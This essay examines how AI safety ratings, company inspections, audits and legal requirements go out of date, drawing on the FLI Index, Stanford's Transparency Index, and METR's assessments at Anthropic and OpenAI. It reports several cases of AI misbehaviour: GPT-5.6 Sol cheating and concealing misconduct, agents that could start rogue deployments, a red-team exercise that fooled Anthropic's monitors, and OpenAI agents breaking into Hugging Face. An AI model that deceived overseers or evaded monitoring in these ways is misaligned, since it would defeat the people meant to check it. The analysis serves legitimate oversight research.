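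Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) uses reports that seven companies submitted on their own models in 2025 and reports that the researchers compiled for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. A company that declines to take part therefore still gets a score, though the researchers may overlook something it has published. SaferAI can score a published framework without the company's help, and MLCommons can test any system it can reach through an API.

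### From cut-off to publication

The Index and the Transparency Index were both published some time after evidence collection or scoring ended. The Index's publication dates come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

| Edition | Evidence or scoring closed | Published | Gap | Major models released in between |
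|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | 8 November 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 24 days | GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 3 June 2026 | 7 July 2026 | 34 days | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; GPT-5.6 Sol, in limited preview |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index 2025 | By October 2025 | December 2025 | At least a month | GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 |

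The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) has a note naming all four models that were released too late to be assessed. The 2026 web page warns only that the evidence stops at 3 June and may omit recent events. That is less helpful, particularly because the introduction to the 2026 edition briefly mentions Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader might assume that the grades cover both, but the reviewers received their evidence before Anthropic released Fable 5 or OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol.

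Within two weeks of the Index's publication, four of the nine companies had released a newer model than the one the reviewers had considered. They included OpenAI, which opened GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days after the Index appeared (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), and xAI and Meta, which had released new versions of Grok and Muse Spark by 21 July.

A month's delay matters less than how long each edition stays in use. If the time horizons of the best models double every four months, they grow by about a fifth in 34 days. But the Winter 2025 edition remained the latest until July 2026, when its evidence was eight months old. At the same rate, horizons would have nearly quadrupled in that time. On 2 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the Summer edition, with evidence six months old. Even if the institute published a month faster,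 its grades would still be several months old for most of the time people rely on them.

### Grades based on models already replaced

In the Summer 2026 edition, the reviewers judged xAI's testing for dangerous capabilities from a November 2025 document about Grok 4.1. The benchmark scores on xAI's sheets are for Grok 4.3, and the section on protecting model weights refers to Grok 4.2. The institute defines the risk assessment domain as covering each company's "current flagship models", but does not explain in its methods chapter why the versions differ. The most likely explanation is that xAI had published nothing comparable about the later versions.

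If so, the old document is good evidence that xAI discloses little about its newest models, but poor evidence about what Grok 4.3 can do. One reviewer complained of "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment, including the lack of any results on AI research. That complaint is about the company's testing and may still be fair. But anyone who read the low grade as a finding about Grok 4.3 would be relying on a dated assessment of a different model.

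The problem is milder in Google DeepMind's sheet. The reviewers had a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro but took much of the detail about its tests from a report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's sheet covers Claude Opus 4.7, although the company had given selected partners a stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. Opus 4.7 was a reasonable choice for judging a public product, but the sheet leaves out the most capable system Anthropic was then supplying to anyone.

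The institute's staff retrieved recent benchmark scores for recent models between 14 and 31 May, but some of the tests were much older. HELM Safety dates from November 2024 and uses two models of that period, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, to judge most of the answers. Three of the eight models with results scored 0.96 or more, so the suite can no longer distinguish well between the top models.

The Transparency Index has clearer cases of replaced models. Its 2025 scores for OpenAI concern o3 and those for xAI concern Grok 3, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 were out before the team finished scoring. Stanford CRFM lists the model's name beside each company's, so readers can see the mismatch, but it gives no reason for it there. Companies and researchers probably need months to prepare and check reports on 100 indicators. An old model is less of a problem here than in a safety test, because what OpenAI disclosed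 about o3 remains public. It becomes a problem when someone uses the score to describe OpenAI's transparency about GPT-5.

One unusually useful entry in the institute's sheets records whether a company released the same version that it had put through its final safety tests. According to the sheets, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai did, while Google DeepMind modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after the tests but described the changes. The institute cannot verify such statements, or OpenAI's survey answer about giving early checkpoints to outside testers. Z.ai's entry is especially weak evidence because the same sheet has no details of the tests.

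### Why raters disagree about the same company

In 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both graded five of the largest American developers.

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | Index: safety frameworks | Index: information sharing | Index: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ | A- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | B | C+ |
| Meta | 22% | D+ | D- | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | C |
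| xAI | 18% | D+ | C | D |

SaferAI called even its highest scores "weak", while reviewers for the Winter edition of the Index gave the same companies middling marks. The ratings differ partly because the standards do. SaferAI compares AI companies with industries that have managed serious hazards for decades. The Index reviewers also aim for absolute standards, but a C in risk assessment, for example, requires only partial testing with little outside input.

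Google DeepMind's ratings are harder to explain. SaferAI placed the company slightly below Meta, but the Index reviewers put its safety framework well above Meta's, even though the institute borrows SaferAI's four headings for that domain. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said that Google did some good safety research but made few firm commitments in its policies. The Index reviewers could weigh the headings as they liked. Google DeepMind also published a new version of its framework in September 2025, after SaferAI's rating and before the institute's cut-off, so some of the disagreement may come from rating different versions.

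The two ratings differ more for xAI. The institute's reviewers gave it a C for information sharing, equal to Google DeepMind's grade, while the Transparency Index gave it 14 out of 100, one of the lowest scores in that index's history. Only two of the institute's ten indicators in this domain concern technical documentation. The others include voluntary pledges, policy positions, talking publicly about extreme risks and returning the survey, which xAI had done that year. The Stanford researchers gave no credit for most of these.

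The age of the evidence probably contributed too. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that xAI shared no information about its model's risks or how it reduced them, whereas the institute noted that xAI had begun to disclose more about its risk assessments. Both can be correct, because the Stanford team scored Grok 3 and the institute had evidence about Grok 4.

### Three ways to read a grade

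A reader may take a good grade to mean that a company discloses a lot, that it manages risk well, or that its current system is safe. Public evidence best supports the first reading. If a company has published its model's standing instructions, anyone can confirm it, and the finding stays accurate until the company withdraws them or releases a new model without publishing its instructions.

Whether a company manages risk well is harder to establish, because outsiders can read its framework but rarely see whether employees follow it. The institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice. A careful company may look negligent because it publishes little, and well-written documents can make a careless company look responsible. Companies can also withdraw their commitments. By the Summer 2026 edition, reviewers had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google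 DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause development, so any credit older ratings gave for those commitments no longer applied.

The overall grade is a poor guide to which system is safer to use. Alibaba Cloud received a D-, yet its Qwen model gave it the highest average of any company on HELM Safety, at 0.98. Z.ai, also with a D-, came first on another Stanford benchmark, AIR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse requests that break laws or company policies. xAI matched Google DeepMind on both benchmarks but received an F for current harms, while Google DeepMind received a C. The reviewers gave xAI the F largely because of reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images of children and to "undress" people in photographs. Those reports are a serious reason for a low grade, but they are separate from the benchmark results.

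The benchmark scores also do not show that Alibaba Cloud's model is safe. On a set of hazardous virology questions from the Center for AI Safety, where lower scores are better, the same Qwen model scored 99.5 out of 100, which implies that it answered nearly all of them. HELM Safety and the virology questions both measure refusals, but they give opposite impressions of the model. This is a problem of construct validity, and a more recent test would not solve it. The institute advises readers to treat benchmark performance as a minimum, and one of its reviewers wrote that the current harms domain is "not a fully representative assessment".

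### The raters' defence and the companies' objections

The raters' main defence is that they have only public evidence to work with. The institute chose indicators on which that evidence shows meaningful differences between companies, and left out matters that companies rarely disclose, such as spending on the security of model weights. This is a good reason to publish a limited rating, but the omitted matters are no less important, and a company with excellent disclosure and badly guarded weights could still score well.

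Raters also cite comparability as an advantage. An auditor's report usually covers one company, while the Index applies the same indicators to nine and leaves most of them unchanged between editions. Large differences in score are therefore informative. Chance or a change of reviewer is unlikely to close the gap between Anthropic (2.66) and DeepSeek (0.47), but could easily reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87).

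A third argument is that grades push companies to disclose more. SaferAI says it wants to make private developers more accountable, in a text reposted as beSpacific's *Are AI companies committed to a safe future?*. Some companies have done what the raters wanted. Anthropic promised in 2025 to publish its whistleblowing policy and had done so by the next edition, and Meta began answering the survey. But approaching laws in Europe and several American states may also have prompted these changes, and xAI stopped answering after receiving poor grades. Stanford's average score fell in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team had made several indicators stricter and added four companies, two of which, xAI and Midjourney, scored only 14.

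The institute also has a stake in some of what it measures. One indicator gives credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be controlled. A company that considers the ban a mistake could run excellent safety tests and still lose credit. The effect on the total is probably small because there are 37 indicators, but the ratings would be more persuasive if the institute left out support for a policy it campaigns for.

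Mistral, which lets people download and modify its models, is the company that has objected publicly. After coming last, it told the news agency AFP that the Index did not suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted the company "many, many times" about the survey without success.

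Mistral has a point about some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which a developer can hardly do after releasing the weights. But Z.ai also releases its frontier models' weights, and its GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, against 0.40 for Mistral's model. Mistral has also published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblowing policy, though releasing open weights does not prevent a company from writing either.

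## Periodic inspections, and the laws that set their timing

Inspectors with access to a company's staff and internal models can learn far more than raters who see only what the company publishes, but their findings still describe the company at the time of the visit. How long people rely on those findings depends on when the next inspection is due and which events trigger an earlier one. Evaluators and companies have mostly settled the timing by private agreement, though lawmakers have begun to set some of the dates.

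### An inspection separate from any release

In a company-level assessment, inspectors periodically examine a developer and all its relevant models, instead of one model before its release. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a plan to do this at several AI companies and combine the results into public reports on the whole industry. The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

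METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains the procedure. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied confidential information about how their staff used AI, how they monitored AI agents, and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made it highly robust against the companies' efforts to stop it.

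METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic inspection is a much more promising way to assess such risks than testing a single model when it goes on sale. An agent working on a company's computers can cause harm before launch, and some internal models may never launch. The three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 were still unreleased in early November, so audits tied to releases would have missed them. METR's spring inspection also missed them because it had ended months earlier.

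METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed. If time horizons double every four months, the best models' horizons grew by about 44 per cent in that time. By 2 December the evidence was more than eight months old, and at that rate horizons would have grown more than fourfold. METR had warned that it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". Readers can tell from this warning which half of the conclusion will go out of date, but METR didn't say when, unlike in its six-month forecast for OpenAI.

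METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Its list of risk assessments did not include a second edition in late October, and METR does not appear to have published one by the start of December. The spring report therefore remains the latest assessment of its kind.

The companies joined voluntarily, and METR let them leave without an announcement at any point before they approved the use of their confidential information. If six companies had joined and two had left after seeing worrying private reports, readers would have seen the same four names. METR also agreed to remove confidential details, and mentioned this in the report only when it judged that a removal mattered a great deal to its conclusions. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between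 companies. Readers therefore can't treat a lack of criticism of a company as a good result for it.

METR disclosed all of this, and the pilot was more independent than much of its earlier work. No company had the right to approve the industry report. METR sent each company a draft a week before publication and made only minor edits in response.

### Updating the inspection for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR reused part of the pilot when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among other material, METR received "updated answers" to key claims in the questionnaire OpenAI had completed for the pilot. METR published its evaluation on 26 June, 102 days after the pilot's window closed.

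This amounts to an accountant's roll-forward. METR started from what it had learned in the spring, asked what had changed, and did new work on the new model, mainly on its capabilities. But for OpenAI's internal practices, METR depended on the company's answers and the incidents the company shared. An accountant could not have relied on the company's word alone, so on those practices the update was closer to a bridge letter.

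The June terms also gave METR less independence, because OpenAI had a right of approval that no company had over the spring report. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions at the company's request. Still, a reader who combines the two documents can't assume that the second has the same standing as the first.

GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated and concealed misconduct fairly openly, and OpenAI had noticed and reported it. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A future update therefore cannot rely on counting incidents, since a fall from twenty to two could mean that the model had improved or that the monitoring had stopped working.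 METR considers it impossible to tell which in an ordinary test before release, because assessors would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An outsider can also review a company's own risk assessment. On 11 February 2026, Anthropic completed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It found several of the supporting claims weak, and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted some results. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

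Later evidence made even more difference to the second review. Anthropic's February risk report also argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of the evidence was a staff survey. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants and overly coarse answer options, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted it in May because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

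An assessment of a fixed model can therefore become better supported over time. The later evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, but it does not show that Anthropic had good grounds for it in February. A company deciding whether to release its next model does not yet have such evidence about that model.

The lack of reports is better evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate a whole field of research than that it had committed no sabotage. Many people had access to the model, and anyone who had automated a field with it would have had good reason to say so. But successful sabotage might go unreported because nobody had noticed it.

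The second review appeared on 8 May, at least 69 days after the period in the report's title. By then Anthropic had given selected partners a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR had limited its conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so the conclusion was still accurate but did not cover Anthropic's best model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) adds that METR had received some of the confidential evidence behind Anthropic's report through other collaborations. Reusing such evidence saves work, but outsiders cannot judge how old it is.

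According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's next report, in August, had a cut-off date of 15 July. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an outside review but had not done so. METR nevertheless spent 11 weeks at the company, during which it examined one of the report's most important claims, about Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (two years' progress in one).

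Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. The public statement was correct on that calculation, but by only 1.5 per cent. METR's plausible range ran from 1.3 to 3, so nobody could have known whether the speed-up was actually below two. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

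Anthropic has since stated in its IPO filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. An investor still relying on the August report would have been wrong about this within months. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from an unusually large training run, which would have caused a one-off jump, and that allowing for this lowers the estimated speed-up to about 1.4. If he is right, the August statement had a comfortable margin, and the filing may rest more on the company's expectations than on the measured pace.

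| METR's work | Date of the main material | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 29 days |
| Frontier Risk Report | Window closed 16 March | 19 May | 64 days |
| Review of the February report on automated research | February | 8 May | At least 69 days |
| Study of acceleration at Anthropic | Data up to late October | 5 November | Two weeks or less |

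METR's shortest delay between its last data and publication was in the study for which it had worked with the company for 11 weeks. One case doesn't prove that longer access shortens the delay, and the earliest evidence in that study was 12 weeks old. But an assessor who is already receiving new data can add it without negotiating access again.

### Matching the inspection to the rate of change

Brundage and colleagues propose three schedules because no single interval suits everything an auditor examines. Auditors would review governance, safety culture, security and incident response in depth once or twice a year, since these change slowly. A training run, a release, further training of an existing model or a serious incident would prompt a separate review of the decisions and safeguards involved. Automated monitoring would run continuously to catch changes in configuration, in the behaviour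 of the public service and in how people use it.

Besides how quickly something changes, an auditor setting the schedule should consider how much a change could affect the risk, how uncertain the earlier finding was, and how much confidence the audit is meant to give. A company might rarely change who can stop a release, but an auditor who had found that arrangement weak would have good reason to check it again within weeks.

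A lead auditor would combine the results from all three schedules. Otherwise, a company could have a good governance review from January, a good release review from April and a clean monitoring record in June, even though nobody had checked whether the April release followed the procedures described in January.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation that followed shows how hard the event-driven part can be. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit initially had two days on site, and six in total after being invited back twice. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had considerably worse judgement than human researchers. The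 team published on 26 August, which is quick for an outside investigation, but a company that had agreed the terms and prepared its records in advance could have given the investigators more time with the evidence.

### What a full audit of every release would cost

A simpler rule would be to repeat the whole audit whenever a company releases a major model. With a major release about every 110 days, each developer would need about 3.3 audits a year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at AAL-1, their lowest assurance level, would cost $300,000–$600,000, which comes to roughly $1–2 million a year per developer. The nine companies in the AI Safety Index would together need about 30 audits a year, at a total cost of $9–18 million.

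These sums are small for the largest developers. $300,000 would have paid for about 13 days of coding-agent use by one of OpenAI's heavier users in October, at customer prices. The cost might matter more to a small company or one that gives its models away.

Time is a greater constraint. A three-month AAL-1 audit that began on the day a model was released would finish about three weeks before the next release, so customers would spend most of the model's time as the latest product waiting for the result. Starting earlier would mean testing an earlier checkpoint, and someone would then have to show that the findings still applied to the final version.

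Companies can afford a full audit of every major release, but the rule becomes unworkable if "every release" includes small changes. A company that altered a filter or a tool once a week would need 52 audits a year, costing $16–31 million. It would also make several more changes before each audit ended, so a full audit of every change would be impossible even if the company could pay for it.

Three AAL-1 audits would cost roughly as much as one deeper audit at AAL-2. The three shallow audits would give newer evidence about each model, while the deeper one would be more likely to find that staff do not follow the written procedures, a problem that could affect every model. If a company can afford only one of these options, the better choice depends on whether its models or its procedures are in greater doubt.

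### Certificates that lapse

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a certificate should be valid only while its assumptions hold. It would specify the model version, the safety settings, how the company supplies the model to users, and which changes count as material. If one of those changes occurred, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. A certificate could also expire on a set date.

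In the invented Heron case, either the extra training or the new tool could have suspended a certificate of this kind, and the rating organisation would then have found no current certificate to cite in June. But monitoring the developer's own systems would not have detected the better hacking methods that outside researchers published in May. A certificate therefore also needs a condition covering outside developments, such as a review whenever a new method greatly improves the performance of similar models.

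Setting the threshold for a material change is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet agreed on one. If each material change suspended the certificate for a two-week review, twelve changes a year would put it out of force for 24 weeks, and customers would soon learn to ignore the suspensions. Three changes a year would put it out of force for six weeks.

A high threshold, by contrast, can miss gradual increases if auditors compare each version only with the one before. Suppose a certificate allows any update that raises a dangerous-capability score by less than 10 per cent, and the developer makes five updates that each raise it by 4 per cent. No single update suspends the certificate, but the score ends up about 22 per cent higher. Auditors can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full audit. Under its policy, Anthropic made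 this kind of comparison when it decided how much testing Claude Opus 4.1 needed.

Someone also has to report the change, and Brundage and colleagues want companies to tell auditors in advance. They think companies have some interest in doing this, because monitoring can also catch accidental damage to a product. That interest is weaker when a report would suspend a certificate just before a large sale. Aviation regulators require approved organisations to seek an amendment when they no longer meet the conditions of their approval, but the regulators have legal powers that a private AI auditor lacks.

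### Assessors who work inside the company

An assessor who works inside a company does not have to wait for it to report a change. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

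METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three planned levels of access. At the middle level, evaluators will receive less information but will still be able to publish without approval. At the lowest level, they will do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is at the lowest level and has been reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could therefore have blocked a SecureBio report but not a METR report, even if both are labeled "independently reviewed".

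OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | Subject at OpenAI | Duration or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, with a team of six |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | A broader test of monitoring, if both sides agree on its scope |
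| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, then about eight more in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Earlier work at Anthropic suggests what assessors can learn from inside access. A METR researcher spent several weeks there acting as a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The researcher also found that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore judged that evading the monitors would be very hard for the AI models of the time, whose written reasoning could be monitored. An outsider with access only to the public product could not have found the weakness or learned why it was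 less serious than it seemed.

Findings made with this kind of access can still go out of date. Apollo will examine several claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert the company and that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A sound finding about a completed training run should remain valid until the resulting model is trained further. A finding about internal use covers only the period up to the last day of the records that Apollo examined. If Apollo leaves after four months and nobody replaces it, that finding will go out of date.

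### The dispute over independence

The main objection to OpenAI's arrangement is that it gives the company too much control. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access for outside evaluators. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements and calls the assessors credible, but argues that the agreements fall well short of that promise. The engagements are short, the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

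The publication terms differ too. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers will then at least know where the gap is, a protection they lacked in METR's spring pilot, where a company could have left without anyone being told.

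Three former OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation also see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and argue that the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls outside assessors negotiating over small improvements in access when the promise should have made that unnecessary. OpenAI had recently dismissed all three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. They may hold a grievance, but they also know more than most critics about how the company treats outside investigators.

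Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the magazine's criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's view that some investigations need long periods on site while others can use finished models or public documents. It also reports OpenAI's statement that the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord. Narrow assessments can be valuable. For example, Transluce might find that OpenAI's own tests miss an important kind of misbehaviour, which would affect every conclusion drawn from them. But four narrow assessments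 should not be mistaken for an outside inspection of the whole company.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to withhold some evidence. In a statement that ETV Bharat published, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic accepted that the company's redactions made METR's study of acceleration harder to check. He argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research would harm Anthropic commercially and increase the risks METR was investigating by helping others go faster. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but most of the reasoning behind that number is secret. The figure is therefore indirect evidence for readers, who have to trust METR's judgement instead of examining the data.

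That trust depends partly on METR's relationship with the companies. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access and computing credits that it uses in its research. It also admits that its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot. Anthropic compared its new arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Working on site probably helps, since the assessments of bank examiners who did so departed more from what public data would predict. But a public authority appoints bank examiners and banks must admit them, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors and need not invite them back.

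Brundage and colleagues recommend payment arrangements that keep auditors financially independent of the companies they examine, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the two. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors may. This last measure would be especially useful against outdated findings, because last year's good result would no longer stand if a company declined to let auditors repeat an inspection.

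### What the law requires, and when

Legislation can require a company to be inspected, but a legal deadline does not guarantee recent evidence. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. That interval suits slow-changing matters such as governance, which Brundage and colleagues would review once or twice a year, but it is too long for findings about what a company's best models cannot do. If an audit takes three months, its oldest evidence will be 15 months old when the next year's report replaces it. With horizons doubling every four months, the best models' horizons would by then have grown more than thirteenfold.

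Rules on reusing earlier evidence matter as much as the interval between audits, because an auditor could publish a report every year and still rely on tests from two years earlier unless the law or an auditing standard prevented it. A law on AI audits could borrow the accountants' distinction between significant and lesser risks. It could require new tests for the most serious risks and let auditors reuse, for example, a description of the company's reporting lines once they have confirmed that it is still accurate.

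California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on companies' own reports and does not require an outside audit. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. A three-month interval suits the pace of development much better than a yearly one.

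Other bills deal more with who may assess AI than with how often. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. A developer would have gained some protection in a lawsuit if its model was certified when the injury occurred. An old certificate would therefore have had direct legal value, making the rules for suspending certificates very important. The bill largely left the design of audits to the private bodies, which would have competed for developers' business and might have been tempted to offer long-lasting certificates.

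AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits mandated by state law, and let the public report auditors' misconduct. The federal Frontier Act would license organisations to assess AI companies. Such measures can make auditors more trustworthy, but they don't stop audit reports from going out of date. Licensing bodies could address this by making limits on the reuse of evidence a condition of the licence.

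The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed rules on updating. A company that signs it must write a report on each of its most advanced models, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. Brundage and colleagues recommend validity conditions of this kind. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation.

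The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power, changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents involving it or a similar model. They also include better evaluation methods and other developments that cast doubt on the earlier tests. That last example would cover the new hacking methods in the Heron case, even though the developer had no part in them. A company that deliberately makes a material change must complete the new assessment before it puts the changed model on the market.

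A company must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It can skip a scheduled update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an already assessed model for every relevant risk.

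The exception for unchanged models saves work, but it also removes a regular prompt to check whether attackers or testers have improved. The company must still update its report if it learns that they have, but it has less reason to look. The model's abilities may also appear unchanged only because the company is still using the old tests.
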